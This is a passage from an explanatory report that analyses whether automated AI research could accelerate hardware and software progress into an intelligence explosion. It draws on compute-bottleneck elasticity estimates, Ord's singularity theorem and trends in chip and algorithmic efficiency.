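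Hooker describes a real case that resembles the lower left of the table. Capsule networks are an alternative design for image recognition that should cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on hardware that suited them, which is why the harm done by the hardware lottery is hard to measure.

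Closer cooperation doesn't necessarily solve this. According to Hooker, a chip has to remain useful for more than three years to be worth making, so co-design has concentrated on models that already have commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the effect as double-edged, because chips that suit today's methods speed up research on those methods but can also lock researchers into them. For example, developers might keep improving transformers, the design behind most current language models, because they suit the hardware, and neglect text diffusion models that could turn out better in the long run.

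The hardware lottery therefore weakens the feedback between hardware and software engineering but does not remove it. Better chips speed up the software research that suits them and may leave other directions further behind. If researchers run out of ideas in the favoured direction, S could slow down even though better ideas exist elsewhere.

### Stable interfaces

Separate teams can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on an interface, such as the list of basic instructions that a processor can carry out. As long as the list stays the same, chip engineers can redesign the processor without breaking old programs, and programmers can rewrite their software without consulting chip engineers. Each team then benefits from the other's progress while knowing little about how it was achieved.

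The division of labour worked well when general-purpose chips improved quickly. Hooker notes that the next generation of ordinary processors could soon overtake a specialised chip, so companies gained little from co-design. As those improvements slowed, companies turned to chips that specialise in the calculations neural networks use most. Designers make these chips more efficient by relying on assumptions about the software, and the hardware and software teams have to consult each other more often when those assumptions change.

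Researchers can also influence what chip companies build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a market to aim for. Something like this happened with pruning, a technique that shrinks a neural network by removing unimportant connections. Hooker reports that existing chips could not take proper advantage of more irregular pruning, but that researchers were already writing special software for it and the first chips with some support for pruned networks had reached the market.

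Such adjustments take time, and the delay matters more when software improves faster. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years to develop and then needs more than three years of use. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for algorithms, S would grow between 240-fold and 730-fold over five to six years. Near the end of its life, a chip would therefore run software hundreds of times as efficient as the software its designers started with. If AI accelerated software research, designers would have to guess even further ahead, or make their chips more flexible and give up some of the efficiency of specialisation.

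## Chip shortages and slow chip-making

Software researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. An automated workforce that doubled every few months would soon have more ideas than it could test, unless its supply of computing power grew too. Chip engineers can increase that supply, but their improvements take much longer to reach a data centre than a better algorithm does.

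*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in 5. Some researchers thought computing power was an engineering problem that scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might be a barrier to explosive growth.

### Unlimited researchers, limited chips

AI developers often spend a large part of their computing power on experiments, according to Cunningham and colleagues. How much a shortage would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily extra researchers can make up for missing computing power. Economists usually combine the two inputs with this formula:

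$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

R is the total research input, C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour. C and L both start at 1, and the two halves give them equal weight. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

$$R = \frac{2CL}{C+L}$$

If C stays at 1, having ten times as many researchers raises the research input to 1.82, and having a hundred times as many raises it to 1.98. Even an unlimited number could only double it. Better chips raise this limit, as the table shows.

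| Research labour | Research input, today's chips | Research input, chips ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 18.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 |

The ceiling is always 2C, so it rises in proportion to H if spending on experiments is constant. If H stops improving, the research input levels off, and software's growth rate then falls because later ideas are harder to find.

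The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies the research input by 4 if σ is 0.67, by 32 if it is 0.83, and by about 1,000 if it is 0.91. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates, which come from other parts of the economy, imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. One estimate of σ for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about 5.

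A developer can raise the ceiling somewhat without new chips, because the same chips can run either automated researchers or their experiments. Suppose it starts with half its chips on each job. As software improves, it needs fewer chips to run the same number of researchers and can move the rest to experiments. Once almost all the chips run experiments, C has doubled, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is four times the original research input instead of twice. Tadepalli omits experiments from the model described earlier and leaves the question of how best to divide chips among all their uses to future research.

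### Evidence from four AI companies

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily computing power can replace researchers, the more of it companies should have bought per employee as its relative price fell.

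By this test, computing power and labour substitute easily for each other, with an estimated σ of 2.58. A fixed supply of chips would then neither put a ceiling on software research nor stop it from accelerating.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which frontier experiments, those close in size to a company's largest training runs, replace computing power as the scarce input. The number a company can run depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of frontier experiments rises too.

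The results disagree because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, computing took up a growing share of companies' research costs. If the input is computation, its share grew as it became cheaper, which suggests companies were using it in place of labour. If the input is frontier experiments, their share grew as they became more expensive, which suggests companies couldn't replace them with labour.

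Neither number is reliable. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, so the −0.10 reflects changes in the number of employees. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. The other estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing. A σ of 0.89 is below the threshold, but with equal weights the ceiling would still be more than 300 times the original research input.

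Whether better chips help also depends on which version is used. If computing power sets the ceiling, doubling H doubles it. If the number of frontier experiments sets the ceiling, better chips would raise it only if research computing grew faster than the size of training runs. A developer that uses its better chips to double the size of its largest training run can run only as many frontier experiments as before.

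Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and still called it mixed. They conclude that software alone probably could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they need to.

### Workarounds

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automated researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm could train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size.

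Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With plenty of AI labour, a developer could check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Research could also shift towards methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks).

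Eth and Davidson think that a fixed supply of hardware would still slow software progress, despite these workarounds. They estimate that r for software is currently between 1 and 4, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of hardware is constant. Software alone would produce acceleration only if r is above 1, which is well inside the lower range.

Reducing the compute needed for experiments also helps less if the effective compute of the largest models grows at the same rate. Suppose a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, and the developer uses it to train a model with twice the effective compute. Experiments near that scale then also need twice the effective compute, so the same chips can run no more of them than before. A developer could avoid this for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments.

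Forethought replies that if frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer frontier experiments, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a constant supply of chips, because total computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more computation the larger the model is. If that is right, some of the improvement Forethought cites came from growth in computing power and would not continue without it.

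Forethought also thinks the economists' ceilings are too low. A ceiling of 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software progress more than ten times as fast with today's chips. Davidson finds this implausible after discussing with AI researchers what so much labour could do. He suspects that even a ceiling of 30 is too low, and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Forethought adds that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude.

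On this basis, Forethought expects a shortage of chips to have little effect until late in an explosion, but its formula suggests an earlier effect. If σ is 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour raises the research input only about tenfold, compared with 32-fold if σ is 1. Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training would rise by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware.

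### When a shortage makes better chips more valuable

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) consider an elasticity of 1, at which a shortage slows research but sets no ceiling. They give computing power a weight of about two-thirds and labour one-third, so adding researchers without adding chips is only a third as effective. Multiplying the r values of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite by one-third gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for software to accelerate alone.

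Better chips would relieve the shortage as well as run more researchers. AI labour is proportional to H × S, and computing power for experiments is proportional to H, so software's research input becomes

$$R \propto H^{2/3}\,(HS)^{1/3} = H\,S^{1/3}$$

Doubling H therefore doubles the research input, while doubling S raises it by only 26%. If chip research needed only AI labour, the condition for acceleration in the two fields together would be

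$$r_H + \tfrac{1}{3}r_S + \tfrac{2}{3}r_H r_S > 1$$

The first two terms describe what each field could do alone. The third arises because better software speeds up chip research, and better chips then let software researchers run more experiments. If r is 1.5 for software, the second term is only 0.5, so software progress could not accelerate with constant hardware. But the two fields could accelerate together if r for chips were even slightly above 0.25.

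A shortage of chips is therefore a serious objection to an explosion in software alone, but a much weaker one to an explosion in both fields. This holds only if computing power is the scarce input. If frontier experiments are the scarce input and training runs grow along with H, the benefit disappears. The condition also includes no delay between designing new chips and having them available.

### From seconds to decades

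The feedback loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. The table combines estimates from Ord, Forethought, Chan and colleagues, and Hooker.

| Improvement | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| New scaffolding for an existing model | seconds to days |
| Further training of an existing model | days to months |
| A new frontier model | about 3 months of training, sometimes more |
| A new chip design | 2 to 3 years of development, then many months to produce in quantity |
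| A new chip factory | years |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | decades |

Six years would allow 24 consecutive three-month training runs but only about two rounds of chip development and production.

Chip research also varies in how soon it can be used. Forethought notes that factories can often start making a new design from a company like NVIDIA immediately, because it uses machines they already have. A better chip-printing machine from ASML helps only after ASML has built it and a factory has installed it. AI could therefore speed up chip design well before it speeds up the rest of the industry.

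Even after better chips are made, they take time to raise the average performance of a developer's chips. Suppose a developer replaces a third of its chips each year with ones that are twice as good. Its total computing power rises by a third in the first year and doubles only after three. Better software can run on all of the chips as soon as it is ready.

### Retraining

The software loop also has a delay, because some improvements can't be applied to an existing model and require training a new one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this would slow an acceleration.

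Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs also have to become twice as fast. A developer can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

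This calculation assumes that training runs gradually become shorter as research speeds up. The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes months. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity after 5 months if retraining takes no time, after 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days.

In all of these cases progress still reaches infinity, because the simulations allow training runs to become as short as necessary. Shorter runs require either giving up some of the gains in ability or spreading the work over more chips at once, and neither can continue indefinitely. The simulations therefore help estimate how long retraining would delay an acceleration, but not whether a minimum training time would eventually stop it.

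### Ord's theorem

Ord shows that a minimum time would rule out a singularity. Suppose A improves in separate generations, which could be AI models or chips. Write T₁ for the length of the first generation, T₂ for the length of the second, and so on, and ΔAₙ for the gain from generation n. A reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

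If only a finite number of generations finish before some date, and each adds a finite amount to A, then A is finite on that date. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations whose lengths add up to a finite time. Their gains must also add up to infinity, or A would approach a limit instead.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, ten generations take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a million take 14.4. Although each generation's time shrinks towards zero, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and even gains that shrink in proportion to 1/n are enough for a singularity.

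Doubling times can be misleading here. If each generation multiplied A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time could fall towards zero while the generation time stayed constant. The constant generation time would still rule out a singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short, since a model can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from rewriting scaffolding to run out quickly unless the model itself improves, which requires a slower loop. Hardware generations are even harder to shorten because each one involves physical production.

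### A floor under Solomonoff's series

Ord illustrates the theorem with a series taken from Solomonoff's work on machine researchers. It works like Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the chips they design, with each doubling of speed taking half as long as the last, but here the first doubling takes two years:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Now suppose no generation of chips can take less than six months, because factories need time to make and test them. The first three generations are unaffected, since they take two years, one year and six months. The fourth would have taken three months but now takes six, as does every later one.

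| Year | Speed without a floor | Speed with a six-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 5 | – | 64 |
| 6 | – | 256 |
| 10 | – | 65,536 |

With the floor, speed doubles every six months from year 3 onwards, which is ordinary exponential growth. Speed still quadruples every year, whereas at the original pace it would grow 41% a year and improve only 32-fold in ten years. Six months is an optimistic floor, given how long chips take to develop now.

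In the table, each generation of chips is exactly twice as fast as the last. By year 3.5, though, the researchers can finish the work for a doubling in three months, and then have to wait three more months for the factory. If they spent that time designing further improvements, the chips of year 4 would be 32 times as fast as the originals instead of 16, and the next generation about 8,000 times as fast. The floor would still prevent a singularity, but growth would remain super-exponential until it approached physical limits.

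Engineers probably can't skip ahead like this for long, because they learn a lot from making and testing each generation. A minimum generation time turns super-exponential growth into exponential growth only if the percentage gain per generation also stops rising. Ord considers it plausible that each generation adds a constant percentage.

### A burst, a pause and a later acceleration

Because software has much shorter delays than hardware, the two may accelerate at different times. Forethought considers a "bumpy" scenario fairly plausible. In this scenario, AI first takes over software research and improves software very rapidly on existing chips. Software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude of improvement. Later, progress accelerates again as AI improves chips and perhaps builds factories.

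The growth equation shows how the pause could happen. Suppose software has become a thousand times as efficient, and a chip shortage has left the research input at its ceiling. If β is 0.5, a given research input produces only about one thirty-second of the growth rate it would have produced at the start. If λ is 1, chips would have to become 32 times as good to restore the original rate. This would take eight or nine years at the 1.5-fold yearly gain in hardware that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

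The pause should be shorter than that, because the software burst also gives chip engineers a much larger automated workforce. But their first new designs still have to go through development and production, so little of this help reaches software researchers for months or years. When the chips arrive, they allow more experiments and more automated researchers in both fields.

If each new generation of chips then takes as long as the last and brings the same percentage gain, software progress may speed up whenever new chips arrive and slow down in between, with no lasting rise in its average growth rate. For the average to keep rising, generations have to arrive faster or bring larger gains. Forethought expects this later acceleration to begin somewhat slowly and eventually become extremely fast.

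Forethought also describes a scenario without this pause. Software improves by six or more orders of magnitude before it slows, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in making chips, so hardware starts to accelerate before software reaches its limits. If the software loop is too weak to produce a burst, progress could begin at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up only as AI and robots take over chip design and production.

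## Trends in hardware efficiency

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. At that rate, hardware efficiency (H) doubles about every 1.7 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate almost the same yearly gain, 1.5-fold. For hardware to contribute to super-exponential growth by itself, the yearly percentage gain would have to keep rising.

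### Computation per dollar

Epoch AI takes each chip's peak speed from its specification sheet and multiplies the operations per second by the number of bits (binary digits) in the numbers the chip works on. A chip therefore doesn't score higher just because it does the same arithmetic on shorter numbers. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by their total price:

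$$H = \frac{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}{\sum_i u_i\,c_i}$$

Here uᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold, pᵢ is the performance of each and cᵢ is its price in 2025 dollars. Across 24 types of chip, the result rose from 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 trillion in late 2025. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year.

Average performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, because buyers spent most of their money on one generation of NVIDIA chips, the H100 and its relatives. It roughly doubled each year after NVIDIA's Blackwell generation arrived. A dollar spent on the GB300, a Blackwell chip, buys about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, so the average rose as buyers switched. Once nearly everyone has switched, the average should level off until the next generation. Three years of data with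 only one change of generation can't show whether the gains per generation are getting larger.

Growth looks steadier over a longer period. The GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, NVIDIA's flagship chip of 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports slower growth, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. But that figure compares successive generations of chips instead of weighting them by sales, so the gap between 32% and 49% is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

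Prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e appears to give nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, partly because Epoch AI bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay. If NVIDIA cut its profit margin, H would rise without any engineering advance.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

Most of the recent growth in computing power came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on the chips in its sample rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the computing power sold each quarter by about 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, of which better chips contributed 0.4.

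Growth in chip spending and growth in performance per dollar can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar improved faster after mid-2024 than before, so the slowdown came from slower growth in spending.

Training costs give a rough check on the rate for chips. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the direct estimate.

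### Computation per watt

Electricity can limit how many chips a developer runs, however cheap they are. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time for computation per watt at two years. The organisation's November 2026 overview of AI chips repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of 29% a year. In one of the overview's examples, NVIDIA's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did in 2020. That is a gain of 32% a year, which supports a rate near the lower figure.

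Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips still draws roughly as much power as before. A developer that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much electricity.

### Memory and connections between chips

An older Epoch AI study, which ALLPCB reposted, found that AI chip speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, after a decade chips would compute about 20 times as fast but read memory only about five times as fast. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

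Manufacturers have since sped up the memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 can read 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second, and the B200 8. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports 23.3 terabytes per second for AMD's MI455X. That is a sevenfold increase over the H100 in four years, though the two chips come from different companies.

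This is the clearest acceleration in the hardware trends, but buyers paid for part of it. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown more than fourfold a year, but Epoch AI calculates this total by multiplying each chip's bandwidth by the number shipped, so the growth reflects both better memory and larger orders.

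NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between chips, has a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second on the H100, according to NVIDIA's specifications. That is about seven times the bandwidth of the standard alternative, PCI Express 5.0. NVIDIA doubled NVLink's bandwidth in each of the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, average of chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
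| Performance per dollar, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Computation per watt, A100 to B200 | 2020–2024 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth, older trend | before 2024 | 18% | 4.1 years |
| Memory bandwidth, H100 to MI455X | 2022–2026 | 62% | 1.4 years |
| NVLink bandwidth, H100 to Rubin | 2022–2026 | 41% | 2.0 years |

Computation per dollar, the measure closest to H, has followed a roughly steady exponential trend with large steps. No growth rate in the table has kept rising for a decade. These trends don't show what would happen if AI did the research, because people did most of the work behind them.

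### Performance on real work

Peak speed leaves out memory and connections, so it can understate a new chip's advantage. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that includes both to estimate how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computation grew 2.6-fold.

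*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article about the index, gives figures for individual chips. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and adds about 1,000 more. On this workload, a GB300 can do eight times as much as an H200, an improved version of the H100. The GB300 costs roughly 1.6 times as much, so it does about five times as much work per dollar, compared with 2.3 times when measured by peak performance. But when Epoch AI checked the index against the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

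The index also predicts a smaller gain from NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which should serve about 2.2 times as many requests as the GB300. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

Early tests of Rubin are more encouraging. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that it delivers five times the GB200's performance per dollar and 5.4 times its performance per megawatt on the DeepSeek R1 model, and they attribute the gains to co-design. However, the GB200 is a weaker chip than the GB300, and the tests covered engineering samples running one model. If gains like these hold up across many models, hardware efficiency for running AI is improving much faster than the 49% trend. If the index is more accurate, Blackwell was an unusually large step.

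Tests on real models also measure hardware and software together. In MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA's results improved by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Comparing a new chip running new software with an old chip's original score would therefore overstate the improvement in hardware.

### Where the gains came from

General-purpose processors show how a long exponential trend can end. The speed of a CPU running a single sequence of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s, but only 3% a year by 2018. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* takes both figures from a lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer use them to make one sequence of instructions run much faster.

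AI chips avoided this slowdown because neural networks suit parallel hardware. Hennessy and Patterson give the example of Google's first TPU, a specialised chip that ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU, with 80 times the energy efficiency. But a company can switch from general-purpose to specialised chips only once, so later designs have to improve on chips that are already specialised.

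Smaller transistors and better manufacturing still matter. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman credits them and specialised designs for 36% annual growth in the 16-bit speed of AI chips. Special number formats and matrix multiplication circuits added to that growth.

Shorter number formats save work by making numbers less precise. A 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Neural networks often tolerate the rounding, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains are used up, with little or no room for the formats to shrink further. The 49% trend excludes this gain, so it could continue without shorter numbers, but extrapolating from the past decade's growth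 in raw operations would overestimate how fast chips can improve in the next.

### The accelerator wall

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University predicted a more general limit in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). Using data on thousands of chips, they estimated how much of the improvement in accelerators (chips specialised for one kind of work) came from better transistors, and attributed the rest to specialisation. In well-established uses such as video decoding and bitcoin mining, most of the gain came from the transistors. They argued that once designers have found a good way to arrange a calculation, they need more transistors to go much further, so specialised chips would stop improving if the number of transistors on a chip stopped growing.

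AI chips have kept improving since 2019, and their transistor counts have kept growing. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, or 2.6 times as many. Much of the increase came from using more silicon. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, each with only 30% more transistors than the H100.

At the same numerical precision, the B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, but its performance per transistor is slightly lower, which is consistent with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument. The GB300 is about 50% faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic with the same number of transistors, but NVIDIA achieved this by cutting some of the chip's capacity for high-precision arithmetic. AI developers can accept that tradeoff, but NVIDIA can't repeat it indefinitely.

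Hardware efficiency could still be far from its limit. Peak speed doesn't measure improvements in memory and interconnect, which account for much of Blackwell's advantage in serving AI agents. If a new type of model needs different calculations, designers could also specialise chips for those.

### The research behind the trend

The best-known measure of research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It divides the total research spending of semiconductor companies by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. The eighteenfold increase between 1971 and 2014 that Thorstad cites comes from this paper and amounts to growth of about 7% a year.

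The earlier comparison with transistor counts gave returns to research (r) of about 5 for chips. Forethought uses the same figure for computation per dollar, counting all research inputs.

The calculation probably overstates r because it uses the eighteenfold increase in annual research, while r depends on cumulative research. Annual and cumulative research grow at the same rate only if effort had already been growing at 7% a year for a long time before 1971. In that case, all earlier research would equal about 15 years of work at the 1971 level. But in 1971 the integrated circuit was only about 12 years old, and the industry had started small. If earlier research equalled only five years of work at the 1971 level, cumulative research grew about 52-fold by 2014, or 5.7 doublings, and r was about 3.8.

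For thinking alone, r would be lower still, because an automated workforce doesn't supply the laboratories and machines. In a Cobb–Douglas model that gives thinking a weight of 60%, an r of 5 falls to 3 and an r of 3.8 falls to 2.3. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make the same reduction from 5 to 3. If laboratories are harder to replace than that model assumes, r for thinking would fall further as the automated workforce grew. Forethought also expects r to fall as chips approach physical limits, but thinks it is probably still above 1.

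More recent spending points to lower returns. NVIDIA's annual reports show that research and development spending rose from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2017 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or about 3.1 doublings. Growing at 49% a year, performance per dollar doubled about 4.6 times in those eight years, which gives an r of about 1.5. This figure is rough because part of the budget went to software, games and cars, and because rising wages mean that the number of researchers grew less than spending. It also leaves out TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, whose work contributed to the same gains.

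The difference between an r of 5 and an r of 1.5 could decide whether progress in chips can accelerate without progress in software. With a 60% weight for thinking, an r of 1.5 falls to 0.9, which is too low for chip progress to accelerate by itself. It could still accelerate together with software, whose r would need to be only slightly above 0.1 if there were no other obstacles. The old Moore's law data suggest that fully automated chip research would accelerate without any progress in software, but NVIDIA's recent spending doesn't settle whether it would.

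### How much room is left

Of the six orders of magnitude by which Forethought thinks chip technology could still improve, about two are possible within the current paradigm. The full six would bring chips to Landauer's limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum energy for erasing one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 can perform up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times that minimum. The room for improvement is smaller than this ratio because ordinary circuits erase many bits in each operation. Forethought's figure of six orders of magnitude for the room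 for improvement would correspond to erasing a few hundred bits per operation.

Landauer's limit applies to energy, not to the price of a chip, so cheaper manufacturing could raise H even after computation per watt stopped improving. Electricity would then make up a growing share of the cost of computing, however. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but no AI developer uses it to train large models.

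At 49% a year, H would take about 12 years to improve a hundredfold and 35 years to improve a millionfold. Suppose instead that automated research made each doubling take half as long as the one before, starting with 1.7 years. H would then improve a hundredfold in less than three and a half years, and the remaining ten-thousandfold in less than two weeks. Production limits would break this pattern long before then, because the third doubling would have to take about five months, far less time than it takes to produce a new generation of chips.

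## Trends in algorithmic efficiency

Software appears to improve considerably faster than chips. Most recent estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency (S) fall between 1.6-fold and tenfold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for hardware efficiency (H). The range is wide because good data are scarce and because some gains that researchers attribute to better software depend on bigger computers.

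### Computation for a fixed result

The usual way to measure S is to choose a level of performance and compare how much computation training needed to reach it in different years:

$$\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\text{computation needed with the old software}}{\text{computation needed with the new software}}$$

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic efficiency for image classifiers. Training one to match AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so S grew 1.7-fold a year.

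Researchers often judge language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to data from 230 language models and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so S grew 2.8-fold a year. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with about a fifth of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and saw no clear slowdown after it arrived in 2017.

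*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold. A study of what open models cost to use, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about threefold.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since become less confident in it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho says the study treated all developers as having equally good software at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. But the study also left out most of post-training, where progress has been rapid. Ho's best guess is now that efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

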